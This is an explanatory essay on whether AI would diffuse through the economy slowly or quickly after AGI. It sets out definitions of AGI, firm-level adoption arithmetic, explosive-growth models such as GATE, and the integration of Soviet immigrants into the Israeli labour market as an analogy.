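# Will AI spread through the economy slowly or quickly after AGI? The arguments from profit, capital and institutions

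## What does it mean for AI to spread slowly or quickly after AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do most or all economically valuable work at human level. Several companies say they aim to build it. People who study the subject disagree about when, or whether, the companies will succeed. They disagree just as sharply about how long firms, households and governments would take to put AGI to work once it existed.

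Economists call the spread of a technology into use its diffusion. One camp expects diffusion after AGI to take a few years, because firms would want to replace expensive labour with cheap software at once and investors would want to fund the change. The other camp expects it to take decades. Electricity, computers and the internet all took that long to change the way most people worked, and this camp expects laws, working habits and shortages of other inputs to slow AI in the same way. The difference matters for planning, because a government could let one generation of workers retire and train the next for different jobs if the change took thirty years, but not if it took three.

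### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who are the best-known defenders of the slow view, base their case on a distinction between stages. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "invention" only for new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. "Innovation" means turning a method into usable products. "Adoption" is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one. "Diffusion" is the broader social process by which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and the law.

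A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), splits diffusion into two parts. In the first, individual users learn what a product is good for. The second is adaptation, the structural, organisational and legal change that often needs many people to act together. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, follows one example through the whole sequence: a language model, then a code editor that uses the model, then individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and finally "extreme personalization", presumably software that fits a single person.

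Each stage has its own pace. A developer can release a product worldwide in an afternoon, but people have to change their routines before they benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. How far AI had spread by then depends on whether one counts people or hours.

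Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas an institution can go unchanged for decades. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. The stages also don't always happen in order. Developers revise their products when users run into problems, and some developers now work on adoption themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their businesses.

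### Potential output, lag and gap

A small example can explain the terms potential output, capability-use gap and adoption lag. Suppose a town has ten dental surgeries, each treating 100 patients a week. A company starts selling booking software that fills cancelled appointments, and a surgery that uses it well can treat 110. Potential output is what an economy would produce if everyone made full use of existing technology, so the town's potential output is 1,100 patients a week from the day the software goes on sale. Three years later, two surgeries have the software and the town treats 1,020 patients a week. The capability-use gap is the difference between what the software could do in all ten surgeries and what it does in two, which is 80 patients a week. The adoption lag is the time between the software going on sale and coming into wide use.

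A gap can be wide even when the lag is short. Suppose that in the fourth year, when five surgeries have the old software, the company releases a version that lets a surgery treat 130 patients. The town now treats 1,050 patients, more than ever before. But its potential has risen to 1,300, so the shortfall has grown from 80 to 250, even though no surgery has become slower to adopt software. A technology that improves quickly, as AI does, will open a wide gap even among eager users.

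### What counts as AGI

The adoption lag for AGI is measured from the date AGI arrives, which depends on how AGI is defined. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes an early definition from 1997 writing on international security. That definition required systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

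Differences in wording like this can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing.

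People who argue about speed also define AGI differently. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as an AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defines it as the complete automation of 95 per cent of such jobs. His "ultimate" definition, which CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition* reproduces from a podcast, is an AI that can do about 98 per cent of all jobs, including physical ones, at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. He prefers the knowledge-work version for near-term debates because he expects robotics to take longer. The economist Tom Cunningham has the strictest definition of the three. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), AGI can do every task that any human can do, including those that need esoteric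 skills and, through a robot, physical ones.

Whether the threshold is 90 or 95 per cent matters much less than whether it applies to desk work or all work. In a hospital, for example, AI might read the scans, write the letters and plan the shifts while human nurses still lift and wash the patients. If the hospital treats hardly more people than before, nursing has become a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. By Alexander's definition, this world has AGI but has gained little from it so far, while by Cunningham's, AGI has not arrived. Cunningham writes that if AI labour and human labour are interchangeable, a remaining bottleneck "must mean we're still in the pre-AGI world". He therefore reads several recent economics papers that predict modest growth from AI as predicting that AGI is decades away. A critic of fast diffusion who points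 to a task that machines cannot yet do may be making the same prediction without realising it.

Cunningham's strict definition also rules out one of the main arguments for gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into tasks that machines have not yet taken over, including some that do not exist today. The list of economically valuable work would therefore keep changing, and AGI would keep getting further away. But an AI that could do everything a human can do could do the new tasks too. Other obstacles would remain even if the AI had every human skill. A law may require a human doctor's signature, a patient may want a human therapist, or a data centre may lack electricity. Cunningham treats such objections separately and accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

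A deeper objection is that performance at work cannot define AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, in which case no AI can do that job, however capable it is. Under such a definition, a legal barrier would delay AGI itself as well as its spread. They conclude that people can call a system AGI only in retrospect.

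Patel infers missing abilities from missing revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so an AI that matched them should earn its makers trillions. Because the makers earn far less, Patel concludes that his earlier definitions of AGI were too narrow. This is a reasonable judgement of the models of 2025, but as a general rule it would settle the whole dispute by definition, because if low revenue always means that AGI has not arrived, AGI can never spread slowly. The same problem affects "transformative AI", which some forecasters define by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The question stays open only if AGI is defined by what a system could do when someone gives it the job, the tools and the permission, and how often anyone does so is treated as a separate factual question.

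### Three disputes that people often merge

Arguments about diffusion are easily confused with arguments about "takeoff", which has two meanings. Capability takeoff is how fast AI improves after reaching roughly human level. According to a summary by Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it slow if superintelligence takes decades or centuries to follow and fast if it takes minutes to days. Economic takeoff is how fast output growth accelerates because of AI. For the AI researcher Paul Christiano, even a slow one means that output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, which is extremely rapid by historical standards.

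The RAND report separates three questions: whether present methods, with more computing power and data, can reach AGI; how quickly AGI-level abilities would change the economy; and how quickly those abilities would keep improving. Answering one does not settle the others. AI could improve quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy barely changed, which worries some observers because outsiders would see so little of the progress. Or AI could improve slowly and still change the economy a great deal, because firms adopted each improvement at once.

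Sarma and colleagues call people "economic skeptics" if they doubt that AGI will transform the economy quickly, though they may well expect AGI itself soon. They tend to expect the transformation in the 2040s or later. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will spread slowly even if its capabilities keep improving, though readers often take them for doubters of the technology. In their 2025 guide, they ask readers not to move towards their view when a new model disappoints, or away from it when one impresses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position more strongly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational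 change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

Business leaders can also be confident in the technology but cautious about spending. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon. Fortune (2026) reported that his company nevertheless spends more cautiously than the giant cloud-computing firms because he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin it.

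### From a year or two to several decades

Patel is among those who expect AI to spread fastest once AGI exists. He expects firms to integrate true AGI, which he defines in terms of knowledge work, far more easily than they integrate a new hire. He gives no figure, but his reasoning is consistent with a lag of perhaps a year or two. Amodei expects more delay. According to notes on the February interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described legal review, security compliance and internal coordination as real constraints, but said AI is still spreading three to five times faster than earlier technologies. At that rate, a process that once took twenty years would take between four and seven. Alexander gives a 50% chance that the lag will be shorter than ten years and a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and in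 their 2025 essay on AGI they apply that forecast even to a system that passes some agreed threshold for general intelligence.

These answers differ partly because they use different endpoints. Alexander is estimating when AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs, which could leave the other half, and nearly all physical work, much as before. Patel is mostly talking about how fast a firm could take on an AI worker, which Narayanan and Kapoor call adoption. Their own answer is about how long it will take for industries to reorganise and for laws and norms to catch up. One could accept Alexander's ten years for office jobs and still expect that wider change to take thirty.

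## Why would the search for profit put AGI to work quickly?

People who expect AI to spread quickly usually start with a single firm's finances. The firm gains from replacing human work with AI if the yearly savings repay the one-off cost of switching within a few years. Much of that cost is complementary investment, meaning the reorganisation, training, data and equipment that a new technology needs before it becomes profitable.

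### One firm's decision

Suppose a market-research company spends $15 million a year on 100 analysts. An AI that does the same work costs $1.5 million a year, plus a one-time $10 million to fit it into the company's systems. Replacing the analysts with the AI saves $13.5 million a year, so the company recovers the $10 million in about nine months.

Now suppose that the company can hand over only 40 per cent of the work to AI, because clients insist on dealing with people for the rest. Suppose also that integration costs $60 million, because the company's records sit in a dozen incompatible systems. Each year it saves $6 million in pay and spends $0.6 million on AI, so it saves $5.4 million overall and takes eleven years to recover the $60 million. A company that requires a 10 per cent annual return would refuse to invest, since at that rate even a permanent saving of $5.4 million a year is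 worth only $54 million.

The price of the AI hardly affects either result. If the AI were free, payback would shorten from nine months to eight in the first case and from eleven years to ten in the second. The speed of adoption depends much more on how much of the work a firm can hand over and how much the handover costs. Much of the dispute about diffusion is over which of these two companies is more typical.

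Evidence from today's weaker AI fits the idea of a high initial cost followed by a gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2025, found that deployment takes a large upfront investment. Firms with the deepest integration had net profit margins about 5 percentage points higher than firms that barely used AI. In comparisons within the same sector and year, shallower levels of adoption showed no significant advantage. Profitable firms can also better afford a deep overhaul, so the higher margins may partly be a cause of adoption.

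Competition makes it more expensive for a company not to adopt AI. Say the research company earns $20 million a year, spends $15 million on analysts and $3 million on everything else, and makes a profit of $2 million. A rival of the same size that has replaced its analysts with AI has costs of $4.5 million. If the rival cuts its prices by a quarter, the first company has to follow, and it now loses $3 million a year. It has to adopt AI to survive, even though most of the saving will go to customers once every firm has done the same.

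The cost of integration doesn't protect established firms for long either. A start-up has no old records to convert, so it can skip most of the $60 million and undercut the firms that would have to pay it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects machines to spread fastest where competition is strongest, replacing consultants and car workers sooner than government workers.

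The researcher Carl Shulman makes a more extreme version of the case in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He imagines computers that match the human brain in ability and energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and a machine that did such work for all 8,760 hours of the year would earn close to $1 million. No existing chip comes near the brain's energy efficiency, but the machine could use thousands of times more power and still earn more than its electricity costs. Shulman also expects companies run entirely by AI to be faster and cheaper than companies that wait for human decisions, and to gradually drive them out of business.

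Firms also have a reason to wait, because a system that is hard to install this year may be easy to install next year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the decision with two dates. At the first, a firm can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys, it pays a cost it cannot recover, but it starts earning at once and learns by doing. If it waits, it finds out how good AI has become by the second date, and deploys only if the gain then exceeds the cost.

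If the research company waits a year, it loses that year's saving. The company with the easy task would lose $13.5 million, so it should start now even if integration would become $5 million cheaper over that year. The company with the hard task would lose $5.4 million, but if its $60 million job would cost only $40 million a year later, it would save $20 million by waiting, so it should wait. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay adoption where integration is expensive. However, the model leaves out competition, and a firm with a cheaper rival may not be able to afford to wait.

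### The world's wage bill

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, estimate that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and think AI would capture much of this under full automation. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project costs less than those workers earn in four days. Heavy spending that brought full automation forward by even one year could be worth trillions of dollars, so Potlogea and Ho argue that very large investments could make sense well before AI earns much.

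The $50 trillion is closer to an upper limit on what AI companies could earn than to a forecast. In the example, the research company pays its AI supplier $1.5 million for work that used to cost $15 million. At that ratio, AI companies would receive $5 trillion of the world's $50 trillion wage bill, and employers and their customers would keep the rest. Competition between suppliers could reduce their share further. The $50 trillion also includes the pay of builders, cooks and nurses, whose jobs an AGI limited to knowledge work could not do.

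Even a small part of $5 trillion a year would be a lot of money, though the investors who pay for the chips risk getting the revenue late. The sum is also big enough to attract people who care about AI only for the return, and they can fund the start-ups that established firms fear.

### Labour that money can buy

A firm that cuts its costs, or an investor who earns a return, can spend the proceeds on more AI. Economists describe the effect with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. Korinek writes the one for today's economy as

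Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is human labour. After AGI it becomes

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where M stands for computers and robots that can do human work. The plus sign means that a machine adds to the workforce just as another person would. Korinek defines AGI by cognitive work, but assumes that robots will soon match people at physical work too.

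In today's economy, people can invest their savings in more capital, but they cannot buy more workers. If a fixed number of workers get more and more machines, each new machine adds less output, until all saving goes on replacing what wears out. In the standard model, long-run growth therefore depends on population and technology, and a higher saving rate raises growth only temporarily. Once savings can also buy M, the workforce can grow as fast as capital. Returns no longer fall in the same way, and an economy that saves more can keep growing faster even if its population never changes. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that after AGI output rises in proportion to compute and labour, and growth in compute drives economic growth.

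Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how fast such an economy could grow. They use the common Cobb-Douglas form, in which output is proportional to L^0.7 × K^0.3. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. They fit the formula to the American economy of 2019 and assume that people invest in AI workers and other capital in the proportions that give the fastest growth. If technology stands still and equipment wears out slowly, the yearly growth rate is roughly

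1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" above 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. At $15,000 per AI worker, the economy reaches that speed if people save a fifth of output, as Western countries have often done.

The weak point is the $15,000 cost, which combines the price of AI chips in 2023 with an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention a higher estimate of 10^16, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and cut growth to 6 per cent. That is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the higher cost would fall to $15,000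 in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out robots, and heavy demand could make chips more expensive. If the equipment lost 30 per cent of its value each year, people would have to save twice as much, as some East Asian countries have done.

Two further arguments in the review depend less on the cost estimate. One is that AI workers could also do research. New ideas make every other input more productive, so growth could speed up from year to year instead of settling at a steady rate. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but on the best available estimates, growth would still accelerate if doubling all the inputs that money can buy raised output by at least 60 per cent.

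The other argument allows for some tasks that AI never takes over. Suppose people still do a tenth of all tasks, and a shortage of that work limits the value of the rest fairly severely. Workers who leave the automated tasks move into the remaining tenth, so the economy gets ten times as much of that work. The abundance of everything else multiplies output by another ten, for a hundredfold increase in all. This assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves thought that all the world's chips in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

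The speed of diffusion matters because a hundredfold increase amounts to growth of more than 30 per cent a year only if it takes less than about eighteen years. Over fifty years, it would be just under 10 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays are possible and that their replies to this objection are not decisive.

They weigh nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and judge that none is likely to prevent it. For example, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway. But even if AGI arrives this century, they consider explosive growth before 2100 only "about as likely as not", meaning a chance of between one and two thirds. This is a much weaker claim than saying AGI would transform the economy within a few years.

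### GATE and its critics

GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, also covers how investment would produce more capable AI. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), money goes into chips and research, which increase useful computing power. Some of that power trains better AI, which can do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

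In the GATE model, tasks that AI cannot yet do act as bottlenecks, and expanding factories or data centres quickly costs more per unit than expanding them slowly. But the model has no separate firms or investors. A single imaginary planner decides how much the world saves and where the money goes, aiming to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, report that growth can pass 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. For growth to pass 30 per cent, AI needs to automate 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that AI developers capture less of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers who lose a task cannot move to another. Growth still reached 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast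 as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. Its standard settings give world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by that figure, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the process might work, not as precise predictions. It also notes that GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and that including it would make growth faster.

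The most awkward result for the profit argument is that investment in AI has been far lower than would be best according to the GATE model. The model's best amount for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Even if companies had spent the whole $500 billion for Stargate that year, it would have been only 2 per cent of that amount. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors were doubtful and that research brought smaller rewards, the best amount fell only to about 15 per cent of world output. They are not certain why actual investment was so much lower. Investors may fear regulation or taxes, or expect robots to be expensive, or they may have noticed something that the model gets wrong.

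Other models that treat AI as labour give much slower growth. Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares a world in which AI remains a tool with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. Across many simulations of 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median case. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of compute could run and how much of its output the economy invested in compute. In about 2 per cent of simulations, the economy with agents grew more slowly because the agents were inefficient and compute was scarce. Korinek reports growth of 18 per cent a year in a scenario where AI can do all work within twenty years. Even among modellers who agree that compute can stand in for workers, estimates range from a few per cent to more than 20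 per cent, depending heavily on the numbers they put in.

### When AI workers become plentiful

In a simpler example, Cunningham imagines 100 million AGIs in the United States, each able to do one person's work, and supposes that their number doubles every year. Labour earns two thirds of national income, so output is proportional to L^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where L is labour and K is capital. If capital stays the same, doubling the labour supply raises output by about 59 per cent (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59), not by a third as his draft says.

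The first years would be slower than that, because people would still make up much of the workforce. With 165 million human workers, an increase from 100 million to 200 million AGIs raises the total workforce by 38 per cent and output by 24 per cent. The fifth doubling raises output by 54 per cent. A richer economy can also build more capital, and Cunningham expects output to double roughly every year before long. He thinks a twenty-year adoption lag would make little difference to this.

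Until capital catches up, each new AI worker adds less than the one before, because more workers share the same factories, roads and laboratories. Each time the workforce doubles without new capital, the value of one more worker falls by about 21 per cent. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) defines AGI as able to do all work, including physical work, and thinks such a shortage of capital is plausible. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous job. If capital grew as fast as the AI workforce and nothing else was scarce, the value of an extra worker would stay the same.

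A fall in the value of work reduces the profit on each AI worker, but a firm will keep adding them as long as each earns more than it costs. In the first example, an analyst costs $150,000 a year and the AI that replaces her costs $15,000. If the value of their work fell by 21 per cent each time the workforce doubled, it would reach $15,000 after ten doublings, when the workforce would be about a thousand times larger but have no more capital than at the start. Investors would have moved their money into factories and other scarce capital long before that, which would make AI workers more valuable again. Adoption could stop much sooner if a shortage of electricity, for example, made AI workers more expensive to run.

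Falling wages could still slow the adoption of AGI at some firms, because human workers would be cheaper to keep. If the analysts' pay fell to $100,000, the company with the easy task would recover its money in fourteen months instead of nine, and would still go ahead. The company with the hard task would have to wait almost eighteen years instead of eleven.

Lower wages also leave workers with less to save, but the investment that growth depends on could continue without their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models AI as something that does the work of labour but that people can own and buy more of, like capital. As automation advances, income moves from workers to owners, and so does saving. The economy reaches "breakaway" when the owners' savings alone can sustain investment.

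### What the argument assumes

The growth models mostly assume that AI is already doing the work it can do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, every AI worker adds to output as soon as someone has paid for it. They found that a delay of a few years in building up the AI workforce lowered growth only slightly. But that is a delay in the supply of AI workers, and a firm facing sixty million dollars in integration costs could still leave them idle. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE does not explicitly model diffusion. These models are good evidence that the reward for using AGI would be very large, but much weaker evidence of how quickly firms would respond to it, which depends on costs like the research company's.

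They also assume that AI can do physical work cheaply. In GATE, software can replace people in every task, although Epoch AI accepts that much of the work would need robots or other equipment. If robots came ten years after AGI for knowledge work, the argument would apply to office work first, and the potential profit would be smaller.

Finally, the argument assumes that whoever decides whether to adopt AI also gets the profit. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models a case where this is false. Suppose a group of radiologists makes $40 on every scan it reads. An AI that prepares the images saves the group $10 a scan, so the group welcomes it. A better AI that reads the scan without a doctor still saves the $10, but the group loses the $40, so it is $30 a scan worse off and has a reason to oppose the AI. Patients might get faster and cheaper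 results, but they don't decide what the group buys. A rival could offer the automatic reading instead if regulators allowed it and insurers agreed to pay.

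## Could AGI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

The market-research company with a dozen incompatible record systems would have to spend $60 million before AI could take over 40 per cent of its analysts' work. Suppose $50 million of this is pay for the programmers, consultants and trainers who do the conversion. AGI could do their jobs too. If it cost a tenth as much, the bill would fall to $15 million, and the company would recover its money in under three years instead of eleven. But some clients would still insist on dealing with people, so the company could hand over only the same 40 per cent of the analysts' work.

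Some people think the effect would go much further. They argue that firms would hardly need to change to use an AI with all of a person's working abilities, because firms already know how to take on people.

### The immigrant argument

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and, where necessary, remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, so his definition covers physical work as well as knowledge work. He responds to the claim that new technologies spread slowly by asking how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants "integrate into the economy immediately", a question Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Byrnes argues that however these immigrants do it, AGI will be able to do it too.

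The argument depends on whether AGI is more like an electric motor or an immigrant. A motor is of little use until someone rearranges the factory around it, but employers don't redesign their firms before hiring an immigrant, who looks for an opening, picks up the local way of doing things and asks when something is unclear. Byrnes also points out that when a population grows through births or immigration, people buy more as well as produce more, so the economy can absorb them. He expects the same of a growing number of AGIs, which would buy what they needed for their projects.

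Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes, and it could start with everything the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that wanted fifty more AI workers could run fifty more copies of one it had already tested.

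Reading the files helps only if someone has written down what a newcomer needs to know. Code records much of this knowledge, and Patel suspects that this is why AI has advanced so quickly in programming. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he has found no way to teach a language model as he teaches them. He also describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this for one laboratory, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently. Most jobs are full of small tasks of this kind.

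In December 2025, Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job. Two months later, Amodei guessed that an AI as good as a human editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. They disagree here about when AGI will arrive, not how fast it will spread, because an AI that couldn't learn on the job wouldn't meet Byrnes's definition of AGI.

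The advantage in hiring has a drawback that Patel does not discuss. If one of fifty accountants misunderstands a tax rule, the firm has to correct a fiftieth of its accounts. If the firm uses fifty copies of the same AI and one misunderstands the rule, the others probably will too. A careful firm would test the AI for longer than it would test an employee, or start with a few copies and add more slowly.

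### Soviet engineers in Israel

Real immigrants also face delays. Most need a visa, and foreign doctors usually have to requalify before treating patients. But once admitted, immigrants can sign contracts, open bank accounts and be sued, none of which an AI can do in its own name. Immigrants also tend to arrive in small numbers compared with the existing workforce, but companies could copy AGI as fast as they could find chips to run it on.

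The emigration of Soviet Jews to Israel in the 1990s comes closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because the immigrants were numerous, highly skilled and faced almost no barriers to entry. *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) puts the inflow at about 711,000 people between 1990 and 1997, into a country that had 4.56 million inhabitants at the end of 1989. By the end of 1993 the arrivals included 57,400 engineers, almost twice as many as had been working in Israel in 1989. The government offered six months of Hebrew lessons, a free training course and housing subsidies.

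Most of the immigrants found work fairly quickly, but much of it was far below their qualifications. Eckstein and Weiss, in *On the Wage Growth of Immigrants* (2004), used labour surveys from 1991 to 2000 to compare immigrants who had been in the country for different lengths of time. The table gives their figures for men who arrived between the ages of 25 and 40 with at least sixteen years of schooling.

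| Time since arrival | Highly paid professional or manager | Lower-paid professional | Manual or unskilled worker | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 21.5% | 8.8% | 48.3% | 21.5% |
| Third year | 32.3% | 10.1% | 47.5% | 10.1% |
| Fifth to tenth year | 43.6% | 14.1% | 38.4% | 3.9% |

Men who arrived between the ages of 41 and 55 did worse. Only 30 per cent of the graduates among them had highly paid professional jobs after five to ten years. Pay was also slow to rise towards Israeli levels. In their earlier paper, Eckstein and Weiss estimated that a highly skilled immigrant who arrived at 30 would at first earn 60 per cent as much as a similar Israeli, and still only 84 per cent as much at 55.

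Whether these immigrants integrated "immediately" depends on whether one counts any job or only jobs that use their skills. Nearly four fifths of the younger graduates in the table had a job within the first year, but it took five to ten years for 44 per cent of them to reach the best-paid professions. An engineer who works on a building site is employed, but most of his skills go unused. A firm could underuse AGI in the same way, for instance by using a system capable of running its research department only to summarise meetings.

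Some causes of the immigrants' slow climb would not apply to AGI. Eckstein and Weiss attribute the climb's slowness to the time immigrants need to learn local skills and find suitable employers, and to employers' doubts about the immigrants' abilities. AGI would speak the language from the start, and an employer who had seen one copy do well would know a lot about the other copies. The Soviet immigrants were also hardly selected, unlike most immigrants. Byrnes has unusually enterprising people in mind, and a developer could choose to copy only its most enterprising AI.

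In other ways AGI might have a harder time. The engineers could take manual work while they looked for something better, which an AGI limited to knowledge work could not do. The influx could also be proportionally much larger. Israel's working-age population grew by 11.6 per cent between 1990 and 1992, whereas the 100 million AGIs in Cunningham's example would add about 60 per cent to the American workforce.

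The evidence on Israeli workers is more favourable to Byrnes. Their wages grew more slowly in occupations that employed more immigrants, but this could be because immigrants ended up in occupations that were already doing badly. To avoid this problem, Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact Of Mass Migration On The Israeli Labor Market*, used the jobs that immigrants had held before they left, which conditions in Israel could not have influenced. She found no sign that the inflow had harmed Israeli workers. Eckstein and Weiss add that the capital stock caught up with the larger workforce after some delay. The Israeli economy absorbed the newcomers, as Byrnes would predict, but it was slow to use their skills.

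### Getting through the door of a large firm

Amodei expects AGI to spread quickly, but he doesn't accept that adopting it would be as simple as hiring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is so easy to set up that a developer at a bank could in principle start using it on the same day as a developer at a start-up. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says the bank takes longer because its lawyers have to review the product, its security and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to arrange access for everyone. Executives who don't follow AI closely have to be persuaded to spend perhaps $50 million. They then have to explain the decision to managers two levels below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. Start-ups and keen individuals adopt a new product many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales".

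After the purchase, the firm may still have to change its security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks new software before release. Amodei says that the AI can do the rewriting, but that someone has to tell it to. AGI that showed as much initiative as an immigrant might not need to be told, but it would still need permission to do it.

Amodei runs the company that sells Claude Code, so he sees these purchases firsthand and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the delay. He also says that many customers now skip parts of their usual procedure because the product is so useful, which suggests that the delay shrinks as the potential gain grows. He forecasts that AI companies would earn trillions of dollars a year within one or two years of building what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He allows that it could take up to five years, but doubts it would. He adds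 another year or two for robots.

But a firm can buy AI without changing how the firm operates. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that businesses are spending billions of dollars to give workers access to AI, but that most have not worked out what to do next. The management scholar Mollick (2026, *The Organizational AI Gap*) spoke to executives at firms that had adopted AI aggressively. They said that in almost every firm, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive and were finishing projects that had occupied dozens of people for months. This caused infighting, because these teams cut across the legal, marketing and sales departments, and nobody knew how to run a company in which three people could do a department's work. These are executives' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that better AI can make a large firm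 harder to manage before it makes the firm more productive.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI could avoid this stage. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in May 2025 that they were "extremely skeptical" of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. Firms would still have to evaluate the agents carefully and fit them into the way people work. They argue that an AI's abilities may be general, but it has to be made useful largely one field at a time. They noted, for example, that no company had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy.

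That example concerns AI that could not yet do the job, so it has little bearing on Byrnes's AGI. The need for evaluation is harder to dismiss, because a firm cannot know that an AI is good enough until someone has tried it. Firms face the same problem with people, and use references and trial periods to deal with it. If an AI's record at one insurer reliably predicted its performance at the next, firms could share the cost of testing, as Patel assumes. But each firm would have to run its own tests if every firm's work were as distinctive as the biologist's slides.

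### New firms instead of converted ones

Patel replied to Amodei that AGI does not need to wait for large firms to decide whether to use it. If the bank JPMorgan or the drug maker Moderna didn't want to use a country of AI geniuses, he said of the AIs, "They'll start their own company."

A technology can spread through an industry when existing firms convert to it, or when new firms use it from the start and take customers from the existing ones. Converting a firm requires the agreement of lawyers, managers and staff, many of whom may lose by it, whereas a new firm needs only one willing owner. The law doesn't let an AI own shares or sign a lease, so a person or an existing company would have to register the business and answer for it. But the new firm could open even if everyone else in the industry refused to change. The teams Mollick describes suggest that such a firm might need very few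 people.

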